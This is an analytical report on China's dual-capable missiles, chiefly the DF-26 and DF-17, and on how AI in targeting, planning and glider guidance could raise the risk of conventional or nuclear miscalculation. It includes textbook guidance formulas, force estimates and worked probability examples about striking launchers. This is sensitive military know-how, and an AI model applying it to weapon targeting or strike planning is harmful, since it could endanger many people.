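# AI in Chinese Cruise Missiles and Hypersonic Glide Vehicles, and the Risk of Conventional and Nuclear Miscalculation

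## The missiles, the software and how a conflict can widen by mistake

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have built one of the largest missile forces in the world. The PLA's Rocket Force operates the land-based missiles, while bombers, warships and submarines carry others. Most of these missiles carry ordinary explosives, a smaller number carry nuclear warheads, and some can carry either and are called dual-capable. Chinese officers and engineers are now applying artificial intelligence (AI) to missile-related work, from sorting satellite pictures to research on steering. The danger is miscalculation, which means deciding to use or widen force based on a false belief about what the other side is doing or will do.

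Suppose that during a standoff over Taiwan, an American satellite photographs a column of six-axle trucks leaving a Rocket Force base. The trucks carry the DF-26, a ballistic missile that can reach the American bases on Guam. An intelligence officer in Hawaii has to tell a commander whether the warheads are nuclear, but cannot determine this from the photograph because the DF-26 can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An hour later, an infrared satellite detects a launch. The officer now has less than twenty minutes to say what the missile carries and where it will land.

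The first difficulty, which analysts call payload ambiguity, arises because the same missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. It exists both before launch, when the truck carrying the missile moves, and after launch, when the missile is in the air. The second, destination ambiguity, arises because the missile can turn in flight. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes two risks of payload ambiguity. A state that attacks dual-capable launchers in a conventional war may hit nuclear weapons and provoke a nuclear reply, and a state under attack from such launchers cannot tell whether the war is conventional or nuclear. Both difficulties exist without AI, so the question is how much AI changes them.

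### How the three kinds of missile fly

A ballistic missile burns its rocket for a few minutes and then coasts, like a thrown stone. Once the engine stops, gravity does nearly all the rest. Over moderate distances, leaving out air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the missile lands at a distance of

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is its speed when the engine stops, θ is the angle of its path above the horizontal and g is the pull of gravity. A radar crew that measures v and θ can therefore work out the landing point while the missile is still climbing. The estimate is sensitive (an error of 1% in the speed moves the answer by 2%, or 20 kilometres in 1,000) but it improves with every further second of tracking.

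Newer warheads make the last part of this calculation less certain. *China's Growing Regional Ballistic Missile Arsenal*, a guide from the defence news site TWZ, describes the manoeuvrable re-entry vehicle. This warhead follows a roughly ballistic path, then steers as it nears the ground to hit more accurately or dodge interceptors. If it has a seeker, a nose-mounted sensor that finds the target at the end of the flight, it can home in on a moving ship. A defender can still predict the region where the warhead will land, but no longer the exact spot.

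A hypersonic glide vehicle, or glider, starts on the same kind of rocket. The rocket releases it at more than five times the speed of sound, and it then glides along a shallow path through the upper atmosphere, using the lift of its body to turn and change height for much of the way. The DF-17, China's best-known glider, reportedly approaches ten times the speed of sound and, by TWZ's estimate, could cover its full range in about 12 minutes. The defender knows the launch point and the first heading, but the target could be anywhere in the fan-shaped area that the glider still has the speed to reach. Each turn slows the glider, so this area shrinks during the flight, but by the time the defender can predict the target well, there is little time left to respond.

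A cruise missile flies under engine power for most of its route, like a small pilotless aircraft. Planners can route it around radars, along valleys and towards its target from an unexpected side, so its heading is weak evidence of where it is going. The familiar kind flies no faster than an airliner and takes nearly two hours to cover 1,500 kilometres. A few newer ones have engines that take them past five times the speed of sound.

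Height matters as much as steering, because a ground radar cannot detect a target below its horizon. The horizon distance is roughly √(2rh), where r is the Earth's radius and h is the target's height. A medium-range ballistic missile at a height of 500 kilometres comes over the horizon about 2,500 kilometres away. A glider at 50 kilometres appears about 800 kilometres away, leaving about four and a half minutes of warning if it travels at ten times the speed of sound. A cruise missile at 50 metres appears about 25 kilometres away, leaving less than two minutes even at subsonic speed. Satellites and radar aircraft avoid this limit because they look down from above, provided they are in the right place and still working.

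No flight path reveals the warhead. A nuclear and a conventional payload of similar weight and shape fly alike.

### The Chinese missiles in question

Most of the ranges below come from the US Department of War's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025). The report's range of 4,000 to 5,500 kilometres for an H-6 bomber armed with the YJ-21 or CJ-20 includes about 3,500 kilometres for the bomber's own range, which leaves 500 to 2,000 for the missiles.

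*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) is the best public source on nuclear roles. It assigns nuclear warheads to only two of the weapons in the table below, the DF-26 and the H-6N bomber's ballistic missile.

Outsiders disagree most about the DF-27. In *Department of Defense Just Released 2024 China Military Power Report*, Andrew Erickson (2024), a professor at the US Naval War College, quoted the Pentagon's assessment that the missile was already with the Rocket Force and likely had a glider option as well as conventional and nuclear capabilities. A year later, the Pentagon listed it for the first time as a fielded conventional missile of intercontinental range (Erickson, 2025, *The Pentagon’s New China Report*). TWZ still treats it as in development, with an undisclosed payload. The Pentagon's newer emphasis on the conventional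 role does not withdraw its earlier assessment that the missile likely has a nuclear capability. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the 2025 edition concentrated on new information and left out many older assessments that still stood.

The DF-17 is a milder case. Beijing calls it conventional, and *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*, from the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the Pentagon does too. But TWZ reports that Chinese media and senior American officers have suggested it is nuclear-capable.

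The evidence is least certain for the missiles that China first displayed at its parade on 3 September 2025. Korda notes that the parade took place too late to be included in the Pentagon's 2025 report. The public evidence consists only of the names painted on the missiles, their shapes and what Chinese state media chose to announce. The display proves that China has given these missiles a public role, but not that its units have them in working order.

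| Missile | Type | Range (km) | Warhead | How sure the sources are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-17 | Glider on a medium-range rocket | 1,800–2,200 | Conventional; some suspect a nuclear option | Fielded; payload disputed |
| DF-26 | Ballistic, land-attack and anti-ship versions | 3,000–4,000 | Both | Fielded; wide agreement on the dual role |
| DF-27 | Ballistic, probably with a glider option | 5,000–8,000 | Conventional; possible nuclear option | Department of War lists it as fielded; TWZ does not |
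| YJ-21 | Ballistic, from ships or bombers | Up to about 2,000 | Conventional | Fielded; range and main targets unclear |
| YJ-15 | Supersonic cruise, anti-ship | No firm figure | Presumed conventional | Parade display only |
| YJ-17 | Glider, anti-ship | No firm figure | Presumed conventional | Parade display; type inferred from shape |
| YJ-19 | Hypersonic cruise, anti-ship | No firm figure | Presumed conventional | Parade display; type inferred from shape |
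| YJ-20 | Ballistic with steerable warhead, anti-ship | No firm figure | Presumed conventional | Parade display; type inferred from shape |
| CJ-10 | Cruise, ground-launched | 1,500–2,000 | Conventional | Fielded; good agreement |
| CJ-20 | Cruise, bomber-launched | Up to about 2,000 | Conventional | Fielded; range partly inferred |
| CJ-1000 | Hypersonic cruise, ground-launched | No firm figure | Presumed conventional | Parade display only |
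| JL-1 | Ballistic, bomber-launched | About 8,000, probably counting the bomber | Nuclear; possible conventional option | Nuclear role well supported; range is China's own figure |

The disagreements in the last column show the payload ambiguity that an officer on watch would face. If specialists with months to study the DF-27 cannot agree on what it carries, nobody will be able to work that out while one is in flight.

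### How large the force is

The Pentagon's count for China in 2024 is about 3,150 ballistic missiles and 300 ground-launched cruise missiles. Defense Intelligence Agency figures that The Washington Times (2026) reported in April break down most of the ballistic missiles into 900 short-range, 1,300 medium-range and 400 intercontinental missiles. According to TWZ, the remaining 550 or so are intermediate-range missiles of the DF-26 class. TWZ puts the short-range force nearer 1,000, which suggests how uncertain such numbers are. It also cites a Pentagon estimate of 600 "boosted hypersonic" weapons, a category that includes both gliders and air-launched ballistic missiles.

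The nuclear part is much smaller. Kristensen and Korda estimate for SIPRI that China had about 600 warheads in January 2025 and about 620 in January 2026. The Bulletin's July 2026 inventory also lists 620, with 601 for forces in service and 19 for launchers on the way, though the Bulletin's web summary of the article still gives about 600. The same two researchers lead both estimates, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the estimates were independent. The Department of War, which has access to secret intelligence, put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2020 it had put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double within ten years, but by its own count the stockpile nearly tripled in four.

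The officer in Hawaii could use these totals to estimate whether a DF-26 is nuclear. Kristensen and colleagues count 300 DF-26 launchers and assume that roughly a third have a nuclear mission, with 100 warheads between them. That is fewer than one warhead for every five of the 550 missiles, so a DF-26 picked at random is probably conventional. But China would not choose which missiles to launch at random, the one-third share is an assumption, and crews can reportedly swap conventional and nuclear warheads fairly quickly. The officer would also have to weigh the consequences if the missile did turn out to be nuclear.

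### Programmed automation and machine learning

Missiles have steered themselves for decades without anything that deserves the name AI. A common rule for homing on a target, proportional navigation, fits on one line:

a = N · V · ω

The missile's sideways acceleration equals a fixed number, usually between three and five, times the speed at which it closes on the target, times the rate at which the direction to the target is changing. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile doesn't need to turn. Engineers wrote this rule, and other engineers can check it. The same is true of the rules used by a cruise missile that compares the ground beneath it with a stored map, or by an older anti-ship missile that turns towards the strongest radar echo in a set search area. Such weapons can still make mistakes, for example when the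 strongest echo comes from a tanker.

In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, or many simulated flights with a score for each, and a procedure adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until the results are good. Once those numbers are frozen, the program gives the same answer to the same input. But because nobody wrote the rule it follows, engineers cannot read off why it gives that answer, so they cannot predict what it will do with an input unlike its training examples. War produces many such inputs, including decoys the enemy designs to be unfamiliar.

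Chinese announcements, arms-fair brochures and Western headlines all use "intelligent" for both kinds of software. Readers can infer little about risk from a claim that a missile is autonomous unless they know which kind the claim refers to.

### Four places where AI can enter

*Planning before launch.* Staff officers choose targets, routes and timing, and test their plans in war games. The Department of War judges that the PLA is "almost certainly" working to add AI to its war-gaming, which is meant to show commanders the likely results of different courses of action. The PLA has not fought a war in decades, so it has little recent combat experience of its own to check these forecasts against. An overconfident forecast of American restraint could lead commanders to choose a dangerous plan.

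Chinese researchers have published work on software that learns in simulation how to manoeuvre a hypersonic glider. If such software reached a fielded weapon, it might make the glider's turns harder for a defender to anticipate. This would add to the destination ambiguity that already exists because gliders can turn under ordinary programmed guidance.

*Recognising the target.* Automatic target recognition is software that labels objects in sensor data, for example as warships or merchant ships. In a missile's seeker, it selects the target in the last seconds of flight, when no person can correct it. Better recognition would spare some bystanders, but when it fails, the missile hits something nobody chose to attack.

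Satellites, radars, aircraft, data links and software form a network that locates targets and passes their positions to weapons. American officials call this network a kill web. The Department of War says China has more than 500 satellites able to collect intelligence, and that the PLA is investing in automated detection and tracking from low orbit. It adds that language models, the technology behind chatbots, could answer questions for officers making decisions. Errors in this network do damage by misleading commanders, who come to believe a false detection or a wrong label on a correct one.

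The evidence is stronger for some of these four uses than for others. The Department of War lists unmanned systems, intelligence collection and analysis, decision support, cyber operations and information campaigns as the military uses of AI in which China invested during 2024, but it does not list missile guidance. It also describes the PLA as still working out its theory of "intelligentized" warfare and experimenting with the tools. There is therefore official evidence of Chinese work on AI for planning and the targeting network, while the evidence for steering and target recognition comes more from research papers and manufacturers' claims.

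On nuclear command, Kristensen and Korda assume that all nuclear-armed states use AI mainly for support work such as predicting repairs, running training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Secrecy prevents outsiders from testing this assumption. China has affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment covers the final order but leaves open how much of the information behind it comes from software.

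### How a conflict widens by mistake

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side deliberately takes an action that crosses a line the other side cares about, without meaning or expecting to cross it. For example, the United States might strike DF-26 launchers only to protect ships, and Chinese leaders might mistake the strike for the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear forces.

Accidental escalation occurs when an act nobody ordered widens a conflict. This could happen if a crew fired a live missile during a drill and killed people on the other side.

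Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Kristensen and Korda give an example of instability. One missile with several warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, so leaders who fear such an attack may feel pressure to launch before it comes.

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, missiles, sensors or command links, so that an attack on one can damage the other. In May 2025, for example, India struck Pakistani air and missile bases with conventional weapons, and analysts believe those bases also have nuclear missions.

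That episode is some evidence against the more alarming accounts. Kristensen and Korda still see a serious risk of sudden escalation in the region, but they write that both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional and succeeded. In a second case, Russia fired the conventional version of its dual-capable Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024, and no nuclear exchange followed. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the case is a poor test of what China and the United States would do. Entanglement makes miscalculation possible, but people can still avoid it if they have time and some reason to believe the other side wants to limit the conflict.

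AI software for planning or for the targeting network can cause inadvertent escalation by leading leaders to order something whose effect they have misjudged. A seeker that picks the wrong ship is closer to accidental escalation, because someone ordered an attack but not on that ship. Steering software mostly affects what the defender can work out in the time available.

### No first use, and launch on warning

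Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, at any time or under any circumstances. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that the government repeated the policy in a white paper on 27 November 2025 and said it would keep its arsenal "at the minimum level required for national security". If American officers fully believed the pledge, much of the payload problem would go away for them, because they could assume that any DF-26 launched in a war that was still conventional carried a conventional warhead.

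They have reasons for doubt. Satellites cannot verify a promise, and the Department of War argues that Beijing increasingly wants its nuclear forces to discourage even conventional intervention, which makes its message less clear and raises the risk of unintended escalation. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, interprets the same expansion differently, arguing from Chinese sources that leaders since the 1960s have sized the force according to whom they regarded as the main adversary, so a larger arsenal need not mean a new strategy. Both interpretations fit the same missiles and silos, so counting silos will not show which is right.

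China is also changing the readiness of its nuclear forces. It traditionally stored warheads apart from their missiles and planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. Kristensen and Korda believe that the great majority of warheads are still in storage, with perhaps up to 34 deployed. The Department of War judges that China probably made progress in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike". This is close to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected but before it lands. The department believes that more than 100 new silos already hold missiles for this purpose, but Korda's team has not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm it.

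Launch on warning is consistent with the letter of no first use only if the warning is correct, since the launch would then answer an attack already under way. If the warning were false, or if the approaching missiles carried conventional warheads, the Chinese reply would be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war, ordered by leaders who believed they were keeping their promise. A Chinese officer at a radar screen would face the same two questions as the American in Hawaii, with as little time to answer them.

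## The DF-26: one missile for nuclear and conventional warheads

China made separate nuclear and conventional versions of the DF-26's predecessor, the DF-21. In *Is It a Nuke?*, a 2020 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, James Acton judged that American analysts could normally tell the long-established nuclear version from the conventional ones in satellite images. Kristensen and colleagues now believe that the DF-26 has completely replaced the DF-21 in the nuclear role. The Washington Times reported that the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress China added 50 DF-26s to its force in 2025.

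### Can crews change the warhead in the field?

The claim that the DF-26 can switch between nuclear and conventional warheads goes back to a November 2015 article in *China Youth Daily*. Wang Changqin and Fang Guangming, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that one missile body could carry either type, and summed up the design as "change the warhead, not the missile". They described the switch as fast and listed conventional warheads for airfields, bunkers and command centres. In *China's DF-26*, the missile analysts Pollack and LaFoy took this to mean that a crew could replace the warhead on a missile already on its launcher. Since there were at least four kinds of warhead, they reasoned that a unit would probably bring spare warheads in another vehicle rather than many extra missiles.

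In 2017, Chinese state television ran a feature on a brigade in training, which P.W. Singer and Ma Xiu identified as 646 Brigade. In the exercise, crews fired conventional missiles, drove to a new position, reloaded and prepared for "nuclear counterstrikes". This is good evidence that one unit trains for both conventional and nuclear strikes. It is weaker evidence that crews swap warheads on the same missile, because reloading puts a fresh missile on the truck, and someone could have fitted the nuclear warhead to it beforehand.

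At the Beijing parade of September 2015, the cover over the DF-26's warhead had a vertical seam, as on the conventional DF-21s. In all the later broadcasts that Pollack and LaFoy examined, the seam was horizontal and the top half of the cover was hinged to the truck. Crews can open and close such a cover repeatedly, which gives them ready access to the warhead. Pollack and LaFoy could not tell whether a crew would work on the warhead on top of the truck or have a loader vehicle lift the missile off first, which they thought more practical.

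The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Nuclear Challenges* (2024) includes a photograph of the same hinged compartment. In the caption, the agency calls the compartment unique among China's nuclear-capable systems and warns that mixing nuclear and conventional capabilities could lead to inadvertent escalation, but it does not say that crews swap warheads in the field. The Washington Times reported that the agency had called the "swappable warhead feature" unique, a firmer claim than the agency made.

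Others have doubted from the start that crews could swap warheads quickly. Jordan Wilson, a researcher for a US congressional commission, argued in 2016 that the modular design probably just let China assign the same launchers to either a nuclear or a conventional brigade, since each brigade had always had only one of those roles. Kristensen and colleagues add that the nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and personnel. Their reporting on warhead custody gives a stronger reason for doubt. Separate units at each regional base store and transport the nuclear warheads, so a launch crew has to wait for a delivery even if the missile's hinge makes the swap itself easier. For mobile brigades, the base rather than the brigade probably also oversees fitting the warheads to missiles.

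The missile's name is also evidence of whether every DF-26 can carry both kinds of warhead. Pollack and LaFoy thought it significant that neither government used letters to separate nuclear from conventional DF-26s, as both did for the DF-21. But the Pentagon now lists three variants, and in September 2025 China paraded a conventional one marked DF-26D. If the letters follow the DF-21 pattern, some DF-26s may be permanently conventional.

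Kristensen and colleagues place the DF-26 launchers in eight brigades, with two more possibly on the way. They name only 646 Brigade, at Korla in the far west, as reportedly having both nuclear and conventional missions. The public evidence therefore supports the claims that the missile can carry either warhead and that at least one brigade trains with both. It does not establish that crews across the force can switch warheads in the middle of a battle, though an American commander would still have to plan for that possibility.

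### Mistakes before anything is fired

Acton argues that ambiguous missiles are probably more dangerous before launch than after it. Most of the debate concerns the minutes after launch, when a defender might mistake a conventional missile for a nuclear one. Before launch, mobile launchers can stay in the field for days or weeks, which gives the other side time to respond in many ways short of nuclear war. Leaders are more likely to choose one of these responses because they are less extreme.

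Acton calls it a false positive when analysts mistake a conventional weapon for a nuclear one, and a false negative when they mistake a nuclear weapon for a conventional one. Once a missile is in the air, a false negative adds little to the danger, since the explosion will matter far more than the misjudgement. But before launch, a false negative can lead a state to carry out an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

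In 1962, American analysts found Soviet cruise missiles at four coastal sites in Cuba and correctly identified them as conventional. A nuclear version with a nearly identical airframe was still in its crates, and the analysts assumed it was conventional too. The Soviet Union had sent about 80 warheads for the nuclear version. American officers therefore planned an invasion without knowing that the defenders could have used nuclear weapons against ships offshore or the US base at Guantánamo Bay.

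The equivalent today would be an American strike on DF-26s that turned out to be carrying nuclear warheads. If leaders in Beijing took it for the first wave of a larger campaign, they could make threats, fit nuclear warheads to other missiles or, in the worst case, use nuclear weapons on a limited scale.

A false negative can also cause American analysts to miss a warning. Suppose that China deploys nuclear-armed DF-26s to show how seriously it takes a crisis, and the analysts classify them as conventional. Beijing would conclude that Washington had seen the warning and ignored it, and might take a harsher step. Something similar happened during the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, when the Soviet Union moved nuclear-armed missiles into East Germany and President Eisenhower probably never learned of it.

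A false positive could occur if China moved conventional DF-26s to threaten American ships and American officers mistook this for preparations for nuclear use. The mistake might make Washington more careful, but it could also lead Washington to disperse its own nuclear bombers or attack Chinese command links. Chinese leaders would see either move as an unprovoked American turn towards nuclear war, because they had moved only conventional weapons and had not expected anyone to misread them.

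Acton's main historical case is from the Yom Kippur War of 1973. An American detector picked up radiation that seemed to come from a Soviet freighter, and the CIA reported that the ship was probably carrying nuclear warheads to Egypt. The report helped prompt an American nuclear alert, which may have led Soviet commanders to begin preparing some of their own missiles. The detector proved unreliable, and Acton concludes that the report was probably a false positive. The case shows that a false positive can set off an exchange of alerts, and that such an exchange can stop without nuclear use.

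Acton worries less about leaders who know that they are uncertain, since uncertainty may hold them back. But leaders tend to assume the worst. During the Cuban crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that the United States had to assume the Soviet MiG-21 fighters in Cuba had nuclear weapons, although he had no direct evidence. President Kennedy thought this unlikely, and he was right. McNamara still wanted any air strike on the missiles to include the fighters. An American commander who assumed that every DF-26 was nuclear might therefore want to strike more of them.

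### An example with assumed numbers

Acton writes that analysts would have strong grounds for calling a DF-26 nuclear if they saw it meet a vehicle that transports nuclear warheads. Nuclear units may also travel with different support vehicles, though he considers this more speculative. A leaked PLA textbook from 2004 recommends camouflage, decoy movements and driving at night, under cloud or between satellite passes.

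Suppose that 100 launchers are in the field and 20 of them carry nuclear warheads. Analysts have found a telltale sign, perhaps a type of escort vehicle, which appears with 60% of nuclear launchers and 20% of conventional ones. They will see it with 12 of the 20 nuclear launchers and 16 of the 80 conventional ones. The chance that a launcher with the sign is nuclear is therefore

P(nuclear | sign) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%

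The sign more than doubles the probability that a launcher is nuclear, from 20% to 43%, but most launchers that show it are still conventional. If an officer accurately reported "nuclear indicators present" and a commander took this to mean that the launcher was nuclear, the commander would be wrong more than half the time.

Now suppose that the United States strikes ten launchers without knowing which ones show the sign. Each has an 80% chance of being conventional, so the chance of hitting at least one nuclear missile is

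1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

On average, two of the ten would be nuclear. A 20% chance of hitting a nuclear one seems tolerable for a single target, but over a modest campaign, hitting at least one becomes close to certain.

The one-in-five figure is an assumption. Kristensen and colleagues count one launcher in three as having a nuclear mission. The risk would rise to 98% if that many carried nuclear warheads, and fall to 40% if only one in twenty did.

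The calculation also assumes that China spreads its nuclear launchers randomly through the force. If instead one brigade in five is wholly nuclear and all ten targets belong to the same brigade, the chance of hitting any nuclear missile falls to 20%, but in those cases all ten would be nuclear. The dispute over brigades therefore matters more than the dispute over hinges. If China keeps nuclear and conventional DF-26s in separate brigades and American analysts know which is which, they can avoid most of the danger by choosing targets only from conventional brigades. This would not work if every brigade is like the one at Korla.

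Separate brigades help only while their launchers stay apart. In 2020, Acton estimated from an old limit on Soviet mobile missiles that launchers might roam about 200 kilometres from their bases. At that range, brigades based more than 400 kilometres apart would not mix. But Chinese missiles travel much farther for exercises, and the textbook describes moving conventional missiles between regions during a war.

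### What American experts did in a Chinese commander's place

How China would use the DF-26 in a war over Taiwan is guesswork. The best-documented guesses are in *China's Theater-Range, Dual-Capable Delivery Systems* (Andrews and Anderson, 2024), a study from the US National Defense University. Andrews and Anderson interviewed 39 experts from inside and outside the US government, using a scenario that the university's wargaming staff had helped to write. Each expert played a Chinese military commander who could use both conventional and nuclear forces. The study merges the players' choices and reasons into a single account of a war set between 2030 and 2035, and does not tally who chose what.

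In that account, China begins with a blockade. It keeps its nuclear-assigned DF-26s and H-6N bombers in their normal routine and sends conventional DF-26s to launch sites to threaten American ships. If the United States decides to intervene anyway, China starts sending signals that are not openly nuclear. It might test the DF-26 against ships, hold a sudden drill for fighting amid nuclear or chemical contamination, or announce a higher alert for its DF-26 brigades.

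If the fighting goes badly, China's signals become more direct. While firing conventional DF-26s at Guam, China might fit nuclear warheads to some missiles, expecting American satellites to notice, and might broadcast clips of crews rehearsing precise nuclear strikes. The commander considers firing one or a few nuclear DF-26s, at an aircraft carrier group or the air base on Guam, only if the campaign is failing. The interviewees were very unsure whether China would use them if Washington treated the earlier signals as a bluff.

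They also disagreed about how the United States should respond to such a strike. All ruled out a matching strike with one or a few nuclear weapons. Some wanted a larger nuclear response, while others thought this would bring China's long-range nuclear forces into the war and preferred a quick conventional victory.

These players were Americans imagining Chinese decisions, so their choices are better evidence of what American officials expect than of what Beijing would do. Those expectations would shape how the officer in Hawaii interprets a column of trucks. They are also contradictory. Andrews and Anderson expect China to do nothing, before or during a war, to help outsiders tell nuclear DF-26s from conventional ones, yet the middle of their scenario depends on Americans noticing when China arms some of them with nuclear warheads. If the Americans failed to notice, they would miss Beijing's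 warning. Or they might mistake the conventional launchers' first moves against ships for nuclear preparations, weeks before any began. During the attack on Guam, they would be watching footage of nuclear drills while missiles of the same type were in the air.

### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Many American analysts suspect that China mixes the two roles on purpose. If the United States cannot tell which DF-26s are nuclear, it may hesitate to attack any of them, so the nuclear warheads protect the conventional missiles. The strategist Thomas Schelling called this kind of deterrence "the threat that leaves something to chance". Pollack and LaFoy compare the mixing to a shell game, in which China makes a few nuclear warheads hard to find by hiding them among many conventional missiles, and to Russian roulette, in which an attacker who fires at missiles presumed to be conventional risks hitting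 a nuclear one. They do not claim to know which, if either, the PLA intended. Andrews and Anderson are more confident that Beijing means to exploit American fears, and report that it has dismissed American questions about the missiles' role.

The other explanation is that one missile that does several jobs can save money and gives commanders flexibility. Wang and Fang presented the DF-26 in much this way in 2015. They noted that China had few nuclear weapons and could form a larger nuclear force at short notice by changing warheads, though they also wrote about deterrence. Chinese experts generally deny that their country set out to confuse anyone. Acton thinks China's long practice of keeping nuclear and conventional brigades separate supports them, because a state that wanted maximum confusion would have mixed the two decades ago.

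Li Bin and Tong Zhao, two Chinese scholars whom Acton quotes, take a position between the two, arguing that Beijing did not plan the mixing but now finds it useful and so has become reluctant to undo it. Their explanation fits the evidence best because it accounts for both the old habit of separation and the present silence about the DF-26.

Ambiguity about which missiles are nuclear can protect China's conventional missiles, but it can also harm China. To stop American analysts from telling the two apart, China might deploy nuclear and conventional missiles together, and so move the nuclear ones earlier than it otherwise would. The United States could interpret this as preparation for nuclear use when China only wanted to protect its conventional missiles.

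### Would a mistaken strike lead to nuclear war?

Caitlin Talmadge, an American political scientist, and Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear strategy, have given different answers. Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that an American conventional campaign could threaten China's ability to retaliate. Wartime leaders would interpret the damage pessimistically and could reasonably fear that the United States was trying to disarm them. Limited nuclear use might then seem the least bad choice, despite China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

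In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation* (2022), Wu does not rule this out but rates the risk as extremely low. Wu argues that China's nuclear forces would survive accidental conventional attacks, that leaders could probably keep at least emergency contact with them, and that the command system puts great weight on preventing unauthorised launches. Leaders who still had nuclear forces and could communicate with them would have little reason to fire early.

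They disagree mainly about which matters more in a crisis, the damage China has actually suffered or the damage its leaders expect. On the DF-26 alone, the numbers support Wu's view, because the missile accounts for only about a sixth of China's warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's intercontinental missiles could deliver over 400. Kristensen and colleagues also suggest that a larger arsenal might make Chinese leaders less worried about its survival and so less likely to overreact.

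But Talmadge's argument holds even if the DF-26 losses are not crippling, as long as Chinese leaders see them as the start of something worse. They would have to make that judgement with damaged radars and little time. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Chinese officials have said in private that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if conventional weapons strike its nuclear forces. Pollack and LaFoy recount that a retired senior Chinese officer reportedly answered "Try it and see" when Americans at an unofficial meeting in Beijing asked what would happen in that case.

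### What AI changes

The errors in Cuba and in 1973 happened without machine learning. AI could change how many launchers an attacker finds and how well the attacker can tell them apart.

In a war, the United States would have good military reasons to destroy DF-26s, since they threaten Guam and ships at sea. Their launchers are hard to find because they are trucks that move and hide. Software that searches satellite images faster than people can would make them easier to find, which would weaken one of the reasons for restraint. It would also add to a wider Chinese worry about whether the country's nuclear missiles could survive an attack. Better identification of which launchers are nuclear would reduce the nuclear risk, because an attacker could leave those launchers alone.

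The table uses the assumed numbers from the earlier example to give a sense of scale. One launcher in five is nuclear in every case. The weak sign appears with 60% of nuclear launchers and 20% of conventional ones. The strong sign, which stands for what good software might achieve, appears with 90% of nuclear launchers and 5% of conventional ones.

| How the attacker chooses targets | Launchers struck | Chance of hitting at least one nuclear missile |
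|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 49% |
| At random | 10 | 89% |
| Only launchers without the weak sign | 10 | 69% |
| Only launchers without the strong sign | 10 | 23% |
| Only launchers without the strong sign | 30 | 54% |

In this example, faster searching without better identification raises the risk from 49% to 89%. Adding better identification cuts it to 23%, but nearly half of that reduction disappears if commanders trust the software enough to strike three times as many launchers.

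Software can probably find a DF-26 launcher more easily than it can identify the warhead. The launcher is a truck of known size and shape that is visible from above, and analysts have many pictures to train a program on. The warhead sits under a cover, and outsiders have few if any pictures known to show a nuclear-armed DF-26. A program could learn only indirect signs, such as escorts or visits to a storage site, and China could imitate or hide these if it suspected anyone was using them. The most promising use of software may be to follow each launcher continuously from the place where it received its warhead, which Acton considers the most reliable way to characterise dual-use weapons. Such a network would help an attacker tell nuclear missiles from conventional ones, but it would also show where every launcher is, which would make a strike more tempting. All of this is inference, and there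 is little public evidence that any military has software able to identify the warhead on a real DF-26.

Engineers who build such software also have to decide which mistake it should avoid. If they set it to miss as few nuclear launchers as possible, it will label many conventional ones as nuclear. Fewer American strikes would then hit nuclear missiles by accident, but officers would receive more false reports that China was preparing for nuclear war. Requiring stronger evidence before the software labels a launcher as nuclear would reduce the false reports but increase the accidental strikes.

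Chinese and American specialists may make this choice differently. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, mainly wanted to reduce false negatives. In early warning, a false negative is a real attack that the system misses. Engineers with that priority would accept more false alarms, and an officer on the other side could not know how they had set the threshold.

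## Chinese research on glide vehicles that steer themselves

The main uncertainty about the DF-17 is where it will land, because its glider can turn for much of the flight, whereas the main uncertainty about the DF-26 is what it carries. Chinese engineers have published research for more than a decade on software to help control gliders, and some of the newer work would let a glider choose its own turns in flight. If the Rocket Force adopted that software, both defenders and the people who launched the missile would find it harder to predict.

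### Why designers want software that learns

The DF-17 probably flies a planned route. Osborn (2026), in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, a review for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, reports that engineers program much of a glider's manoeuvring before flight. Planners choose the turns and load them into the onboard computer. In the air, an autopilot follows rules that engineers have written and corrects small errors to keep the glider on its route. The people who launched the missile therefore know where it should be at every second, even though a defender may find its path unpredictable.

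In the SIPRI volume *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Lora Saalman (2019) describes the problems that Chinese engineers hope machine learning will solve. The forces on a glider change quickly with its speed and height, and engineers cannot predict them exactly, particularly in the final dive. Corrections must also be fast, because a glider moving at three kilometres a second travels three kilometres while its computer spends one second working out a correction. Interceptors change course when the glider does, so anyone planning a route in advance has to guess what they will do.

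Reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that trains a program on scored simulated flights, does the slow computation on the ground before launch. In flight, the trained program only has to turn the latest sensor readings into a command, which takes milliseconds. The drawback is that designers no longer have a route they can inspect beforehand.

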